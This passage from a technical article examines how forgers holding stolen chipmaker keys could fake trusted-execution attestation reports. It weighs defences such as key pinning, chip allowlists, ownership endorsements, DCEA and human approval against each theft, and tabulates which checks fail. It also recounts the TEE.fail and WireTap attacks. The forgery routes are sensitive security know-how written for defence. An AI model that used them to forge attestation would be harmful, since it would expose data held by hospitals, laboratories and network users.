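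Over the weekend, the company also starts replacing the old root certificate in those of its programs that check each other's attestation reports. The certificate is part of their code, so replacing it changes their measurements, and the company has to publish new reference values and restart the servers. If it restarts 500 servers at a time, in four batches a day, the work takes five days and continues into the second week. Customers who have not received the new measurements will reject servers running the corrected programs.

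A company with 10,000 Milan servers would fare worse if the stolen key were AMD's root key. Milan chips also use that key to verify their bootloader, so new certificates would not stop them from running firmware signed by the thief. Even after every customer had installed the new root, anyone who got control of a server could load such firmware and copy the chip's device key. Unless the chips can be made to reject the old key, the company would have to replace the processors or rely on its own control of the servers.

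## Added checks that a forger would still have to pass

A company that controls its own servers knows which processors it bought, which building they are in and when it planned to restart them. A verifier can check facts like these in addition to the chipmaker's signature, so a stolen key alone is not enough to pass.

How much a check helps depends on which key the forger has. The comparisons below assume the forger has stolen only one kind of key, which may be a device key, an issuing key, a root key or a firmware signing key. They also assume the verifier accepts whatever certificates arrive with a report, because a verifier that downloads chip certificates from the chipmaker is already harder to fool.

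### Listing the chips and pinning their keys

Suppose the cloud company runs the hospital's program on 40 servers. The hospital could keep an allowlist of those 40 chip identifiers and reject any report that names another chip. Chuang and colleagues, who carried out the TEE.fail attack, suggest admitting only processors known to be in physically secure places.

The list stops a forger who extracted a device key from a second-hand processor, because the certificate for that key identifies a chip that isn't on the list. The forger would need the key of one of the 40 listed chips, and so would need access to the machine that contains it.

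A thief with the issuing key can get past the list without going near the servers. The identifiers aren't secret, because each server normally puts its own in every report it sends. The thief generates a key pair, picks a listed identifier and signs a certificate that ties the identifier to the new public key. A thief with the root key can do the same after creating a false issuing key.

The hospital can stop both by pinning, which means storing each chip's public key in advance and accepting no other. The forger's certificate may name a listed chip, but it contains the forger's public key, which doesn't match the stored one. To pass, the forger needs the private key inside the real chip, which can't be computed from the issuing key or the root key. A thief with the chipmaker's store of chip secrets could compute that private key, so pinning wouldn't stop them.

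The hospital would have to update its pins because device keys change with the firmware version. If it collects a new public key after every update, it might collect a false one. AMD's key service issues certificates for firmware versions that AMD hasn't released yet. The hospital could therefore download the keys for the next 10 SEV firmware versions combined with the next 30 microcode versions on the day the servers arrive. That makes 300 keys per server and 12,000 in total, which take up a little over a megabyte. The pins would still give no protection for a chip whose key someone had extracted before the hospital pinned it.

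A thief with the firmware signing key has to run malicious firmware on one of the 40 chips. The pins then match because the chip's own key signs the false report. The cloud company could do this easily, but an outsider would first have to take over a server.

The hospital also has to trust whoever supplies the list. If the cloud company supplies it, the company could include a chip from its own workshop.

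Neither method can single out a machine when the report doesn't identify the chip. If the operator has set the identifier to zero, the hospital has no entry to look up. If the report is signed with a loaded key, the hospital could pin the public half of that key. This would expose a forger who had made a different key, but every machine that shares the loaded key would pass, and so would a laptop with a copy of the private half. To use either method properly, the hospital needs reports that include the identifier and are signed with the chip's own key, which some cloud companies don't offer.

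### Proving which data centre a machine is in

Members of the public who use the hospital's service have no list of its servers. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a protected program runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. Two published designs provide this evidence in different ways.

Intel's design is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement that the operator of a machine signs. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define its format. It works like this:

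1. The operator reads the machine's platform instance identity, a number of 16 or 32 bytes that Intel's attestation evidence also contains.
2. The operator, or someone acting for it, signs a statement that the machine with this number belongs to a named owner, and gives an expiry date.
3. The verifier compares the number in the statement with the number in the evidence. If they match exactly, it attaches the owner's name to the result.

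The endorsement defeats someone who extracted a device key from a processor in their own possession, because no reputable operator would have endorsed that machine. It probably wouldn't stop a thief with Intel's issuing key. The endorsement is tied to the machine's identity number and not to the chip's public key, which the format has no field for. Intel's certificate for the machine contains the same number, so the thief could copy an endorsed number into a false certificate and present it with the operator's genuine endorsement. This is an inference from the format, not a demonstrated attack. The hospital's list of identifiers has the same weakness.

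The statements can also go out of date. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke a single statement. Bronk and colleagues advise operators to keep the period short. An operator can also reset a machine, which gives it a new identity and makes the old statement useless. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until the statement expired or the operator updated its records.

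The second design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), is by Rezabek and colleagues, who built it on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a separate security chip that records hashes of a computer's start-up software and signs them. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. In the stricter form of the design:

1. The processor measures the hypervisor and other host software at start-up and stores the results in the TPM.
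2. The host creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones.
3. The enclave puts a hash of that key's public half into its attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the processor's report, the TPM's evidence and the provider's certificate, and confirms that the measurements in the two sets of evidence agree.

The key hash in the processor's report prevents an attacker from running an enclave at home and borrowing TPM evidence from a machine in the cloud, because the hash would belong to a different key. The design assumes Intel's keys are secure. A forger who has one of them can write the processor's report with whatever hash and measurements the borrowed evidence requires.

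That forger would still need TPM evidence from a machine that the provider had certified. It would probably be enough to rent such a server, start the approved host software on it and copy the TPM's responses. The rental would leave an account and a payment record with the provider, which is more of a trail than forging on a laptop would leave. The provider itself would not need to rent, because it already has the servers.

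Both designs require the operator's signature, so the operator's signing key also becomes worth stealing. Bronk and colleagues let each verifier decide whose endorsements to trust.

### Evidence from two vendors

A verifier can require reports from two companies' chips, such as an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. TEE.fail passed such a check with one stolen Intel key, because the only link between the two reports was in the forged processor report.

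The link therefore has to be in evidence the forger can't write. For example, the server's manufacturer could give the second chip a certificate that names the public key of the processor installed beside it. A thief with Intel's root key could still invent a processor key, but it would not match the one in that certificate. The manufacturer would in effect be pinning the processor's key, and the verifier would have to trust both the manufacturer and the second chipmaker. DCEA links the two in the other direction, from the processor's report to the TPM, so a stolen Intel key weakens it.

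Even a sound link doesn't stop the machine's owner from extracting the processor's key and then using the second chip in the same rack.

The hospital could instead use two servers, one from Intel and one from AMD. If it only wanted correct results, it could run the analysis on both and compare the answers, so a forger with one company's key could not change the result unnoticed. But the patient records would be at greater risk of exposure, because both servers would hold them and theft of either company's key could reveal them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains this difference. It proposes multi-party computation, which splits data among machines so that no single one can read it, but which is slower and uses much more network traffic.

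### Firmware that needs more than the vendor's signature

A verifier can pin firmware hashes by keeping its own list of accepted ones. It can then detect malicious firmware with a valid signature if uncompromised code calculates the hash and the report includes it. AMD's reports don't include the hash.

Pinned hashes do nothing against the other three thefts. Someone who writes the whole report can copy the right hash from a genuine one.

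The verifier also needs a trustworthy source for the hashes. If it copies them from the vendor's signed list, a thief who also has that list's signing key can add an entry. If it calculates them itself, it needs published source code and a reproducible build. The Ritual essay criticises Google for offering neither for the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. Google signs the expected measurements, so a customer can recognise the approved firmware but can't easily find out what it does.

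A stronger barrier is a chip that requires a second signature, from the server's owner. When the server arrives, the owner generates a key pair and burns a hash of the public key into the chip's fuses. The chip then runs only firmware that both the vendor and the owner have signed, so a thief with the vendor's key would also need the owner's key to load firmware on that server. Caliptra, an open-source security block for server chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, supports both signatures.

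The thief could still buy a chip of the same model and, as its owner, sign malicious firmware with both the stolen key and the owner's key. The second signature therefore needs to be combined with an allowlist.

The second signature is also useless when the owner is the suspect, such as a customer who wants to copy a laboratory's model. The laboratory could ask to hold the second key, but then it could block the customer's security updates.

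### Approval that doesn't depend on the chip

A key broker can apply rules unrelated to attestation. It might answer only requests from a private network, require the requesting site to log in, or wait for an employee to approve the release. These rules work equally well against all four thefts, because none of the stolen keys helps a forger log in or get the employee's approval.

An outsider would have to steal a password or certificate for the network, or trick the person who approves requests. The laboratory has to trust its approvers and network administrators. The customer who hosts the server is already on the network and is expected to ask for the key, so these rules barely hinder the customer. If an approver phones the site to ask whether a restart is genuine, the customer's staff will answer.

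Human approval is practical only for rare events. The company with 10,000 servers in the earlier example handles about 333 restarts a day, and approving them at five minutes each would take nearly 28 hours of work every day. A laboratory that releases a model to a customer's site a few times a year could spend an hour on each request and send someone to watch the machine start.

### Each check against each theft

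In the table, a check stops a thief if passing it takes more than the stolen key. The check fails if the thief can pass it with that key and information that isn't secret, or with genuine evidence from any other machine.

| Added check | Device key | Issuing key | Root key | Firmware signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of chip identifiers | Stops the thief unless the chip is listed | Fails, because the thief certifies their own key under a listed identifier | Fails in the same way, using a false issuing key | Stops the thief until their firmware runs on a listed chip |
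| Pinned public keys | Stops the thief unless the key comes from a pinned chip | Stops the thief, whose own key doesn't match | Stops the thief for the same reason | Stops the thief until their firmware runs on a pinned chip |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | Stops the thief unless the operator has endorsed the chip | Fails, because the thief copies an endorsed identity | Fails in the same way | Stops the thief until their firmware runs on an endorsed machine |
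| DCEA | Stops the thief until they obtain TPM evidence from a certified machine | Stops the thief until they obtain the same evidence | Stops the thief until they obtain the same evidence | Stops the thief until they control a certified machine or borrow its TPM evidence |
| Second vendor, linked only by the processor's report | Fails, because the thief borrows genuine evidence from another machine | Fails in the same way | Fails in the same way | Fails, because the firmware can sign a false link |
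| Second vendor whose evidence names the processor's public key | Stops the thief unless they can also use the second chip in that machine | Stops the thief, whose own key doesn't match | Stops the thief for the same reason | Stops the thief until their firmware runs on that machine |
| Pinned firmware hashes | Fails, because the thief writes the expected hash | Fails in the same way | Fails in the same way | Stops the thief if honest code calculates the hash, but fails for AMD, whose reports have none |
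| Owner's signature on firmware | Fails, because the thief doesn't need to run firmware | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason | Stops the thief on other people's chips but not on their own |
| Private network or human approval | Stops the thief until they get onto the network or deceive the approver | Stops the thief in the same way | Stops the thief in the same way | Stops the thief in the same way, unless they operate the machine |

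AMD's root key for Milan also approves the bootloader, so a thief who has it can use the methods in the last column too.

Pinned public keys are probably the easiest protection to add against a stolen root key, since they need no new hardware and no cooperation from the chipmaker beyond its existing certificate service. They work best against outsiders, because a cloud company that runs the pinned chips could use an interposer to extract a key from one of them without stealing anything from the chipmaker.

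A public log of every certificate and firmware release a vendor signs would also help if verifiers rejected anything not in the log, because a thief would then have to publish each forgery.

### What changed after the 2025 attacks

The blockchain networks had the most to fix, because many admitted any machine with a valid report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an interposer attack on older DDR4 servers, which researchers disclosed four weeks before TEE.fail. They used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network and received the secret its confidentiality depends on. Their paper recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary parties as trusted participants.

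According to the essay, every network that published a response to the two attacks already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network now lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically, because Microsoft signs a certificate chain showing that they run there. Other machines need a place on an allowlist or a vote by the network's members. BuilderNet, which the TEE.fail researchers had attacked in a test setting, restricts participation to approved operators and known internet addresses.

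Secret Network and three other projects also announced a joint Proof of Cloud effort. zkVerify (2025), which joined the alliance behind it, describes the effort's aim as a shared public registry of verified hardware. According to the Ritual essay, when it was written, people still vouched for each machine individually, outsiders couldn't search the registry, and the stronger levels based on TPMs and continuous monitoring were only plans. If the registry records only identifiers, it also has the same weakness as the hospital's first list.

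Microsoft and Amazon both provide a signature that identifies their cloud. Google did not tie its TDX reports to its own data centers when the essay appeared, though the essay's author had heard that work on this was under way. So anyone could download the firmware that Google publishes, run it on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looked like one from Google's cloud.

There is little evidence that these measures work. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that DCEA prevents relays by an attacker who controls the host's software, but their proof assumes trustworthy chipmaker keys and a provider that protects its machines. Chuang and colleagues report the move towards location checks and allowlists but test neither. No one appears to have published the most relevant experiments, in which researchers would try a forged chip certificate against an allowlist or an ownership endorsement.

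### Trusting the operator again

Attestation was supposed to let customers use a server without trusting its operator, but most of these checks depend on the operator vouching for the server. A reader of the Ritual essay asked whether it was simply saying that enclaves don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The author replied that the 2025 attacks require physical access, which a guarded data centre denies to attackers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that customers already relied on the operator for this, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Proof of Cloud makes that reliance explicit and identifies a company that customers can hold responsible. Customers would trust the operator to guard the building and keep accurate records, and the chip would still prevent the operator's software from reading their data.

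The reply is convincing as long as the chipmaker's keys are safe. If the operator obtains a stolen root key, it can read the data in an emulated enclave and also sign the statement that its machine is trustworthy. The hospital would then rely on the cloud company's reputation, as it would without attestation. The essay concedes that a government able to compel both the cloud company and the chipmaker could similarly defeat the arrangement.

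An operator's assurances are least reliable when the operator is the suspect, as when a customer holds a laboratory's encrypted weights or a chip owner reports to a regulator. The laboratory or regulator would need to pin the chips' keys itself before delivery and inspect the machines afterwards.
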